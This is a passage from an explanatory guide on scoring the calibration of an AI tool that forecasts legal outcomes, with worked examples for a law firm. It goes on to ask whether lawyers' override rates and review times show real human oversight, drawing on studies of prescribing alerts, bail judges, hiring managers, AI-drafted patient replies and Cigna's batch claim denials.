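| All | 200 | 114 | 57% | 44.90 |

At 90%, each win has a squared gap of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each loss has a squared gap of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so 36 wins and 14 losses add up to 11.70. The total for all four levels is 44.90. Dividing by 200 gives the average, 0.2245, which is the Brier score.

A perfect score is zero, but 0.2245 is hard to interpret without a benchmark. The natural benchmark is the base rate, here the 57% of decided matters that clients won. Stating 57% every time would have scored 0.2451, so the tool did slightly better. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the 30 matters it put at 20%. In the 50 matters it put at 90%, it scored 0.234, worse than the 0.224 that a flat 57% would have scored.

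Exaggerating does not improve the expected Brier score, where lower is better. A lawyer who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70% (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) but 0.25 by stating 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the Brier score for this reason.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score can be poor because the stated probabilities are wrong, because the tool cannot tell strong cases from weak ones, or because the cases are hard to call. A standard formula separates the three:

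Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed win rate at each level, weighted by the number of matters. For the firm's tool it is 0.0091. Confusingly, a low figure is good.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each level's win rate and the overall win rate, with the same weights. It is 0.0297 here, and higher is better.
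- Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by its complement, 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.2451. It depends only on the cases.

The sum is 0.0091 − 0.0297 + 0.2451 = 0.2245, as before. The split is exact only when every matter in a group has the same stated probability, which is true after rounding.

The uncertainty term largely determines the Brier score, so fixed pass marks are misleading. Bernstein's documentation labels any score above 0.15 "miscalibrated". If the firm's tool had given probabilities that exactly matched the observed win rate at every level, its reliability term would have been zero, but its score of 0.2154 would still have been labelled "miscalibrated".

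A reliability diagram plots the same information, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. The firm's tool has points on the diagonal at 20% and 50%, but its point for 70% lies slightly below the diagonal and its point for 90% well below, which means that the tool overestimated the chance of winning at those two levels.

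Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of matters:

ECE = (50 × 0.18 + 80 × 0.05 + 40 × 0 + 30 × 0) ÷ 200 = 0.065

ECE is easy to understand, but one weakness is that it depends on how the analyst groups the cases. Suppose a tool gives clients an 80% chance of winning in 50 matters and a 60% chance in another 50, and clients win 35 matters in each set. If the analyst groups the matters by stated chance, the ECE is 0.10. If the analyst puts all 100 in one group, the average stated chance and the win rate are both 70%, so the ECE is zero.

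It also does not show whether the stated chances were too high or too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports average confidence minus accuracy as a separate figure. For the firm, the average stated chance of 63.5% minus the 57% win rate gives an excess of 6.5 points.

### Why a calibrated tool can still be useless

A tool that gave 57% for every matter would have an ECE of zero on these 200 cases, compared with 0.065 for the firm's actual tool. But its resolution would also be zero because it would never distinguish one claim from another, so it would be useless for deciding which claims to contest. A firm that chose software on calibration error alone could buy such a tool.

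Correcting the stated probabilities doesn't help with this. *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (2026), a paper on AI confidence in financial decisions, relies on a result by Rabanser and Papernot that the usual recalibration cannot change how a tool ranks its predictions. If the firm relabelled the tool's 90% as 72% and its 70% as 65%, the Brier score would improve from 0.2245 to 0.2154, but the same 50 matters would be at the top.

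Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the decision. A partner with time to review 20 matters a month can take the 20 least certain, which requires only a good ranking. A lender deciding how much to stake on a prediction needs an accurate probability. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) argues that only calibration supports deferral, in which the tool passes uncertain cases to a person. That seems right if the firm has promised to keep errors below some rate, but too strong if it only wants the doubtful cases reviewed first.

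### What 200 matters can establish

Clients won 72% of the matters at 90%, but another 50 matters of the same kind would probably give a different figure. A confidence interval gives a range of true win rates that are compatible with the results. The Wilson interval suits small groups like these. If p is the observed win rate, n is the number of matters and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

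[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Stated chance | Wins | 95% Wilson interval | Contains the stated chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 of 50 | 58.3% to 82.5% | No |
| 70% | 52 of 80 | 54.1% to 74.5% | Yes |
| 50% | 20 of 40 | 35.2% to 64.8% | Yes |
| 20% | 6 of 30 | 9.5% to 37.3% | Yes |

The log establishes that the tool is overconfident at 90%. If the true win rate at that level were 90%, clients would win 36 or fewer of 50 matters only about three times in 10,000. The log doesn't establish overconfidence at 70%, because clients could easily win 52 of 80 matters even if the tool were calibrated. To show that a true rate of 65% falls short of 70%, the firm would need more than 300 matters at that level. The last two rows don't establish good calibration either, since the true win rate at the 20% level might be 10% or 35%.

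A simpler interval is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), but it fails when p is near 0 or 1. For ten wins out of ten, it runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the firm can't lose, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. Both intervals assume that the matters are independent. If 20 of the 50 came from one employer's redundancy round and depended on the same point of law, the firm has much less evidence than 50 independent matters would provide.

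The summary scores are uncertain too. Even a perfectly calibrated tool would average an ECE of about 0.046 in a log of this size, because chance moves the observed rates away from the stated ones. The firm should compare its 0.065 with that figure rather than with zero. The tool's lead of 0.0206 over the base rate has a standard error of about 0.015, so 200 matters are too few to establish that the tool beats a constant forecast of 57%.

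Small firms don't need to program these calculations themselves. The US medical devices regulator, the FDA, lists a free software package called Calzone that calculates ECE and several other measures with confidence intervals. It is intended for AI in medical devices, but the arithmetic is the same in other fields. The FDA warns that the results may be misleading if the cases are unrepresentative or the recorded outcomes are wrong, and both problems are common in professional advice.

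### The 300 matters that settled

The other 300 matters have no win or loss to score. If all of them had gone to a decision, the overall win rate could have been anywhere from 23% (114 of 500) to 83% (414 of 500). Those extremes are implausible, but nothing in the calibration log rules them out.

Settlement isn't random, so the decided matters may not represent the rest. Lera and colleagues studied 102,721 US civil cases and trained a model to forecast, at each filing, whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. About a quarter of the filings whose outcome was easiest to forecast came from cases that settled. The share rose to over half for filings of low to intermediate difficulty and fell to about a third for the hardest. They acknowledge that part of this pattern follows from how they measured difficulty, but the pattern suggests that decided cases overrepresent the clearest and the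 most doubtful disputes.

In the law firm, the tool also affects which outcomes the firm observes. When it puts a client's chance at 20%, it will usually recommend settling, and the matter reaches a tribunal only if the lawyer overrides it or settlement talks fail. Lawyers probably override most often when they know favourable facts the tool lacks, so the six wins out of 30 may overstate how often clients would have won across all the matters the tool put at 20%.

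The firm can recover some information from settlements. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues did so by scoring each case against the lawyer's minimum goal. Out-of-court settlements resolved 59% of the cases, and each settlement either met the goal or did not. The retailer's lawyer could write: "The retailer will pay no more than £8,000 in total, by judgment or settlement. 70%." The firm could also treat settlement as a third outcome with its own probability, as Lera and colleagues do. This measures whether the tool can predict how a matter will end, but not whether settling was wise.

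### Late outcomes, new versions and advice that changes the result

Cases that are easy to predict tend to be resolved first. In Lera and colleagues' data, cases that lasted longer were already harder to predict at their first filing. A firm that scores this year's matters in January will therefore be scoring mostly easy ones, and the tool will look more accurate than it will two years later. A firm can address this by grouping matters by forecast date and publishing the number still pending beside each score. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues lost 39% of the cases in their initial survey because courts postponed the trials beyond the end of the study. If those cases were harder to predict than the rest, the lawyers were probably more overconfident than reported.

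A new model version starts a new series. If the firm's tool changed halfway through the year and each version had 18 wins in 25 matters forecast at 90%, the interval for each would run from 52% to 86%, which is much wider than the full-year interval but still excludes 90%. Changes in the law have a similar effect even if the software stays the same. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes the risk that a new justice or a newly politicised area of law can make patterns from earlier terms less informative for a model that forecasts US Supreme Court votes.

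The firm might collect data faster by running old matters through the new version. But if the new model's training data includes the published judgments, it may be reproducing known outcomes rather than predicting them. Stiglitz avoided this problem by training on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and testing only on 2024.

Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. If a tool gives a legal claim a 35% chance of success because a witness statement is missing, the lawyer may obtain the statement and win. The log then records a poor forecast, although the warning was useful. Similarly, a doctor who treats a patient promptly after a high-risk warning may prevent the predicted illness. The firm should make each forecast conditional ("if we contest on the present evidence") and record any major step taken afterwards. An analyst can then score cases with such steps separately, but can't determine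 what would have happened without the advice.

### When only an expert panel can decide

Many professional questions, such as whether a settlement was the best available, have no later outcome that reveals the answer, so a panel of experts has to judge what the right answer was.

Dolphin and Knowles show how to compare doctors with an AI model fairly. For each of 78 skin cases, they held out one of the case's three dermatologists and combined the other two's ranked diagnoses into a reference answer. They then graded the held-out dermatologist and the model against that answer, allowing both the same number of diagnoses. Repeating this for each dermatologist gave 234 comparisons.

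The doctors often disagreed. The held-out dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the others' top choice only 28.6% of the time, and the best model's matched 29.1%. Without the human figure, a reader might conclude that the model was wrong in about 70% of cases. On an easier test, which counted a match if any of the permitted diagnoses appeared on either colleague's list, the dermatologist scored 74.4% and the best model 68.4%.

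A law firm could ask two or three lawyers to assess a random selection of settlements without seeing the tool's output. The panel should first agree on what counts as correct. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on AI answers to medical image questions, notes that calibration is much harder to measure in open-ended clinical work, where an answer may be partly right. It helps to split a long output into yes-or-no claims, such as "the summary states the correct notice period". An output that agrees with the panel may still be wrong, because experts can share a mistake.

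### How well calibrated professionals are

The lawyers studied by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues estimated their chance of success at 64% on average, and 57% succeeded. The errors were larger at the extremes. Civil lawyers who were more than 75% sure had an average confidence of about 81% but met their goals 63% of the time. The 65 least confident lawyers estimated 27% on average, but 48% succeeded. Some of this pattern would appear in any noisy set of estimates, because extreme estimates tend to be partly error.

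Lawyers with more than ten years' practice were no better calibrated than the others. Listing reasons why they might fail before estimating their chances did not improve lawyers' calibration either. The average estimate was 64.3% with or without the exercise. These results suggest that even a senior lawyer's confidence needs checking.

Doctors' estimates can be much less accurate when a condition is rare. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes a survey of 414 family physicians who estimated the chance of disease in standard cases. Their median estimate for breast cancer before any test result was 10%, while the published evidence suggested 0.2%. The survey compared estimates with known disease rates rather than with the outcomes of the doctors' own patients, so it shows poor knowledge of base rates more than poor judgement about individuals.

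### How well calibrated language models are

In most studies, a language model answers a question and gives its confidence as a number. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models this way and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within a year, they gave an average confidence of 34%, though the true chance of being right was under 10%.

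*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions from 20 specialties. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated. Averaged across the models, ECE was 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so an overall figure could hide a weak area. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of that spread is probably due to chance.

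A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 because its confidence is too low. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't imply at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, although Boie and colleagues also suggest that it does.

Newer models have often been better calibrated in medicine, though not always. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found GPT-5 slightly underconfident on medical questions and the older GPT-4o overconfident. A Mistral model was right about half the time while stating confidence close to 100%. On *ConfidenceBench*'s mixed questions, however, the recently released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of 15 models, 0.367. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would have earned a better score, 0.1875.

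Evidence on legal AI is thinner. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer AI services on 60 Indian contract-law scenarios, asking for a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave 4 wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10, Perplexity gave 9 and Meta AI gave 19. All three did worse on the ten cases about recently changed law, where accuracy was between 50% and 70%. These counts don't measure calibration, because they omit how many verdicts given with a confidence of 9 or 10 were right. The prompt also told each service to answer as a senior jurist, which may have raised its stated confidence.

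*ICBCBench* (2026) tested AI systems on financial research tasks and found only six that were both accurate and well calibrated. Some of the others had calibration errors above 80%, meaning they were almost always sure of answers that were almost always wrong.

Models built to forecast legal outcomes do better. When Lera and colleagues' model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95% to 97% of the time. It gave a probability that high for only about one filing in twenty, whereas the law firm's tool stated 90% in a quarter of its decided matters. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a tool that often gives near-certain forecasts about litigation deserves suspicion.

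Stiglitz's model had an ECE of 0.058 and a Brier score of 0.17 on the votes of Supreme Court justices. Stiglitz compares the Brier score with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain that the justice will vote to reverse. This is a weak benchmark, because about 65% of the votes were to reverse, and someone who stated 65% every time would have scored about 0.23. The model still beats that score, but by a much smaller margin. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, raise a similar objection to accuracy figures for four general-purpose models, because much of the models' success with individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignments rather than analysis of the case.

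Newer versions have replaced most of the models in these studies, and exam questions are tidier than client files. The findings are a good reason to distrust a stated confidence of 90% until the firm has tested it, but they can't show the correct figure for the firm's own tool and kind of work.

### Scoring the tool and the professional on the same cases

Once the log contains both parties' probabilities, the firm can compare their accuracy, but only on claims that both have forecast. Suppose the tool scores 0.2245 across 200 decided matters, and a lawyer who recorded a first view in only 80 of them scores 0.19. If the tool scored 0.18 on those same 80, it was more accurate than the lawyer on them, and the lawyer's score is better than 0.2245 only because those matters were easier.

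The firm should therefore compare the tool and the lawyer matter by matter. In the retailer's case, the squared gap was 0.4225 for the tool and 0.1600 for the lawyer's first view, a difference of 0.2625 in the lawyer's favour. The firm averages these differences over all shared matters and calculates a confidence interval for the average. This is more precise than comparing two separate scores, because a matter that surprised everyone counts against both the tool and the lawyer.

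Scores are also harder to compare when the lawyer and the tool had different information. The retailer's lawyer had read the minutes of the disciplinary hearing, and the tool did not have them. The result still helps the firm decide whose estimate to trust in practice, but it doesn't show that the lawyer reasons better. Stiglitz's comparison of a model with a crowd of human forecasters has the same problem, because the people could read commentary and wait until just before the decision, and the model could not. The crowd predicted more individual votes correctly (about 80%, against 74% for the model), while the model predicted more case outcomes correctly (82% against 76%). With fewer than 60 cases in the term, the difference in case outcomes could be due to chance.

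People and AI models sometimes score about the same. ffrench-Constant and colleagues had one volunteer answer all 200 of their questions, with internet access and a minute for each. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, and the two best models scored 0.103. One person can't represent a profession, but the result shows why a firm should measure its own staff before assuming that either people or software are better at judging their own uncertainty.

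The firm should also score the lawyer's final estimate. If final estimates have lower Brier scores than first views over many matters, consulting the tool probably improved the advice, although rereading the file may have helped too. In the retailer's case, the final estimate scored worse than the first (0.2025 against 0.1600) because the lawyer moved five points towards the tool's estimate, which turned out to be wrong.

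## What override rates reveal about the quality of review

The law firm's lawyers overrode the tool in 60 of 500 matters, an override rate of 12%. A partner or a regulator can't tell from the rate alone whether 12% is good. A low rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody reads its output properly, and a high rate could mean that the tool is poor or that its users are stubborn. The table shows four hypothetical firms with 500 outputs each.

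| Firm | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Override rate | Right overrides | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: excellent tool, careful lawyers | 10 | 10 | 2% | 9 | 1 |
| B: poor tool, inattentive lawyers | 150 | 10 | 2% | 9 | 141 |
| C: poor tool, careful lawyers | 150 | 150 | 30% | 135 | 15 |
| D: excellent tool, stubborn lawyers | 10 | 150 | 30% | 9 | 1 |

Someone who reviewed only the overrides could tell C from D, because 90% of C's overrides were right and only 6% of D's were. They could not tell A from B, because both have an override rate of 2% and got nine of their ten overrides right. B's lawyers missed 141 errors, but those are all among the acceptances.

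### Counting the errors that lawyers missed

Suppose the firm asks a panel of experienced lawyers to review all 60 overrides and a random 60 of the 440 acceptances. The panel finds that 42 of the overrides were right and that the original reviewers should have overridden 6 of the 60 sampled acceptances, or 10%. If 10% of all 440 acceptances were wrong, the original reviewers missed about 44 errors.

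| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer accepted | 396 | 44 | 440 |
| Lawyer overrode | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 414 | 86 | 500 |

The catch rate is the share of the tool's mistakes that the lawyers corrected:

catch rate = right overrides ÷ (right overrides + missed errors) = 42 ÷ (42 + 44) = 49%

The estimate of 44 missed errors is imprecise because it is based on only six cases. The Wilson interval for 6 out of 60 runs from 4.7% to 20.2%, or about 21 to 89 missed errors, so the catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 32% to 67%. Even so, without the sampled acceptances, the firm would know only that 70% of its overrides were right, which a partner could easily mistake for the share of errors caught.

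The overrides corrected 42 mistakes and introduced 18, so the firm ended up with 24 fewer wrong recommendations than if it had always followed the tool. That figure doesn't depend on the sample, so it holds whether the lawyers missed 21 errors or 89. The lawyers also chose their overrides with some skill, since 60 matters picked at random would have included only about 10 of the tool's estimated 86 mistakes.

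These counts give all mistakes equal weight. A firm that regards settling a winnable claim as worse than contesting a weak one should count the two separately. The counts are also accurate only if the panel is right, and panels of professionals often disagree.

### The record from prescribing alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides for longer than anyone else, mostly with older software that applies fixed rules, such as warning when a dose exceeds a set limit. The doctor has usually already chosen the drug when the alert appears, so overriding it means keeping to the original plan. With an AI draft or recommendation, accepting the output is usually easier. High override rates in hospitals therefore don't imply that professionals will often override newer AI tools, but the studies do show that override rates are a poor measure of the quality of review.

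HealthExec's *Study* describes outpatient research in which Karen Nanji and colleagues reviewed 157,483 alerts and found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. They examined 600 overrides in detail and judged 53% appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney-related alerts at almost the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney-related ones.

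Inpatient results from a 793-bed teaching hospital follow a similar pattern. Over three years, staff overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. About 60% of the overrides that researchers assessed were appropriate, but this average hides large differences between alert types. The share was 96.5% for allergy alerts and only 2.2% for alerts suggesting a different drug because of poor kidney function. In their review of 23 studies, Poly and colleagues found that override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

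Clinicians who override many alerts aren't necessarily careless. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates for drug-interaction alerts, and judged 68.2% of the sampled overrides appropriate. By contrast, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and that only 29.4% of the sampled overrides were appropriate.

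The reason a prescriber gives for an override doesn't establish whether the override was right. At one hospital, researchers reviewed overrides for which the prescriber had chosen the reason "inaccurate warning". The prescriber was right to override in 40 of 48 allergy cases but in none of the 15 drug-interaction cases.

Inappropriate overrides can precede harm. Researchers in six intensive care units reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Among patients who then received the drug, they recorded 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The comparison is more convincing because the reviewers who assessed the injuries did not know how their colleagues had rated the overrides. But 52 of the 56 injuries were only "possible", so something other than the drug might have caused them.

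A log can also misclassify what people did. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts from a hospital emergency department in Seoul. According to the log, doctors had overridden 200 and accepted 182. But patients' records showed that doctors had often withdrawn an order after an alert and then prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides raised the total to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 logged acceptances were overrides. The law firm could have the same problem if a lawyer clicks "accept" and later sends the client different advice. Its panel should therefore compare the tool's output with the final letter rather than rely on the click.

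The Seoul study also shows that a very high override rate can be mostly justified. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant, so a perfect doctor would have overridden the rest, about 93%. The doctors overrode almost exactly that share, but their overrides included 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. The reviewers' judgements are uncertain, because the three of them agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant (a kappa of 0.47) and less well on whether doctors had responded appropriately (0.28).

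### When overrides make decisions worse

An override can be sincere and well explained but still worse than the recommendation. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. A test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could override the rating. The study counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made after the firms introduced the test.

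Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed for 6% to 7% less time, even compared with the hires of managers at the same location with similar applicants. This matters to employers because the firms paid for several weeks of training and the median worker stayed only 99 days. At the firms that measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

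One objection is that managers may have made exceptions because the green applicants were unusually weak or had turned down offers, which the data did not record. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants first chosen over them, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate was too noisy to be conclusive.

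The evidence on bail judges is stronger because the researchers could estimate how the tool would have done in each judge's place. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases in a large US city, where 62 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. A tool estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, but the rate differed greatly by type of recommendation. They rejected about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

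Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court, just as the law firm can't observe how a settled claim would have ended. If Angelova and colleagues had considered only the best and worst possible outcomes for every detained defendant, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. They got a much narrower answer because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift. Lenient judges therefore released people similar to those whom strict judges detained, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' results to estimate the missing outcomes. They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse just for releasing more people.

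On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% outperformed it. Both groups overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a manager could not have told the two groups apart by their override rates alone, and knowing the judges' years of experience would not have helped.

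The groups seem to have differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

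An override rate can also change without any improvement in decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

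These results may not apply to professional advisers. The bail judges studied had one legal objective, usually made their decision before the hearing, and saw the defendant by video for less than five minutes. A lawyer may have spent days on a file, and may override a sound prediction because the client wants a public ruling. Hoffman and colleagues likewise warn that managers' judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs. Still, both studies undermine the assumption that most overrides happen because the professional knows better than the tool.

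### When people catch faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what people do when a tool is wrong. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs and showed workers the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

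Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, hotline workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the hotline workers had picked out the more serious calls. Hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a call uninvestigated if it was displayed as highest-risk. They investigated 66% of these calls overall, but only 57% of those the software had put in this category by mistake.

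The workers took some account of the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have belonged in the highest-risk category, and afterwards 71%. But they may not have noticed the fault. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, so their decisions might have followed the correct score even if they never suspected that the displayed one was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to those records and earlier training in deciding without a score both helped. Workers hired after the tool arrived might do less well.

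These results are compatible with those on bail. The hotline workers partly corrected a malfunctioning tool, but this doesn't show that they could outperform the same tool when it worked. They were also less consistent in correcting scores that were too high. An override based on a document the tool didn't have, as in the retailer's case, deserves more confidence than one based on a different reading of the same facts.

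### Automation bias with current AI tools

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a lawyer settles a strong claim because the tool recommended it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it. If the tool does not flag that an employee filed a claim too late, a lawyer who relies on it may miss a complete defence. The log has no entry for a warning the tool never gave, so a panel has to read the file to find omission errors, as well as checking whether each output is accurate.

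The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Legal advice involves both kinds of task. A lawyer could trust the tool's summary of a contract too much and its estimate of a tribunal's decision too little, and the two errors together could produce a moderate override rate.

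Recommendations can change decisions even when people are free to ignore them. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation may reduce the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If so, some people accept recommendations to protect themselves rather than because they agree, and readers of a log can't tell the difference unless it includes the person's first view.

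The clearest recent evidence on missed errors comes from a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. Some of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average and sent some of them without edits. They therefore caught about one-third, which is at the bottom of the range estimated for the law firm. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately.

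Clinicians in the Kenyan primary care clinics did slightly better, keeping about 42% of the tool's actively harmful recommendations out of their final notes. Both figures depend on how obvious the errors are, so neither is a general rate for doctors. Biro and colleagues' result also does not show how often an AI tool makes such errors in normal use.

Edits are poor evidence that someone checked the content. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In pilots with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts, but when they did they almost always edited them. A log of these pilots would record a lot of human activity, but some of it may have concerned length and tone, since the drafts were generally longer than the clinicians' own replies.

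A larger study from 2026 suggests that much of the editing is substantial work. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* reports that a Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and concluded that AI drafts can add to clinicians' editing. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". A clinical mistake is harder to catch in a fluent draft than in a clumsy one, so a firm shouldn't check less because the wording is polished.

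Better tools may not solve this problem. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality. Those with the lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. This effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. If the law firm's override rate falls from 12% to 4% after an upgrade, the new version may make fewer mistakes, the lawyers may have stopped looking for them, or both. Checking a sample of acceptances from after the upgrade would help to separate the two explanations.

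### What review times add

Review times can show that a careful review did not take place. In 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the US health insurer Cigna used an algorithm to flag claims in which the test or treatment did not match its list of accepted diagnoses. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

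One Cigna medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. At 1.2 seconds each, that would have taken 20 hours. No doctor could read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not open the files, yet each denial carried a doctor's signature. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled, so it had data it could have used to spot the problem.

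Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of a lawsuit over the system proceed that year. The judge dismissed the claims for denial of benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. The case was still far from trial in August 2026. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed to finish written arguments in March 2027 on whether the case could be a class action.

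Complaints would have been a poor check on these decisions. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his vitamin D test. Cigna upheld its refusal, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. If most people pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than appeal, a low number of successful appeals doesn't show that the original decisions were right. Similarly, a low number of client complaints doesn't show that a law firm's advice was right.

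A longer review can still be too short, so review time should be compared with the time that the particular task requires. A later report about Cigna, published by the physicians' group PNHP, describes internal dashboards with a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance. Although that is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, some medical directors complained that they could not do the job well in that time. If the law firm's tool produces a 2,000-word analysis, a lawyer who reads 250 words a minute needs eight minutes to read it once. A lawyer who accepts it after 30 seconds has not read all of it on screen, but might have printed it.

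A long interval is much weaker evidence. The retailer's lawyer received the output at 10:12 and overrode it at 11:30, but could have spent most of those 78 minutes on the phone to another client. A short interval may not indicate poor review if the lawyer had already formed a careful view and the output agreed with it. The spacing between decisions is often more informative than any single interval. Twenty acceptances in one minute suggest batch approval, even if each output had been open for an hour.

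Review times also vary for reasons unrelated to how carefully people review. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies to patients and found that doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found that drafts could cut response times by about 20 seconds, or 7%. Neither result shows whether doctors caught more or fewer errors. A firm would have to compare the error rates of fast and slow acceptances to learn that. The law firm's panel found only six errors in its sample, too few to make that comparison.

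### Comparing the view before and after

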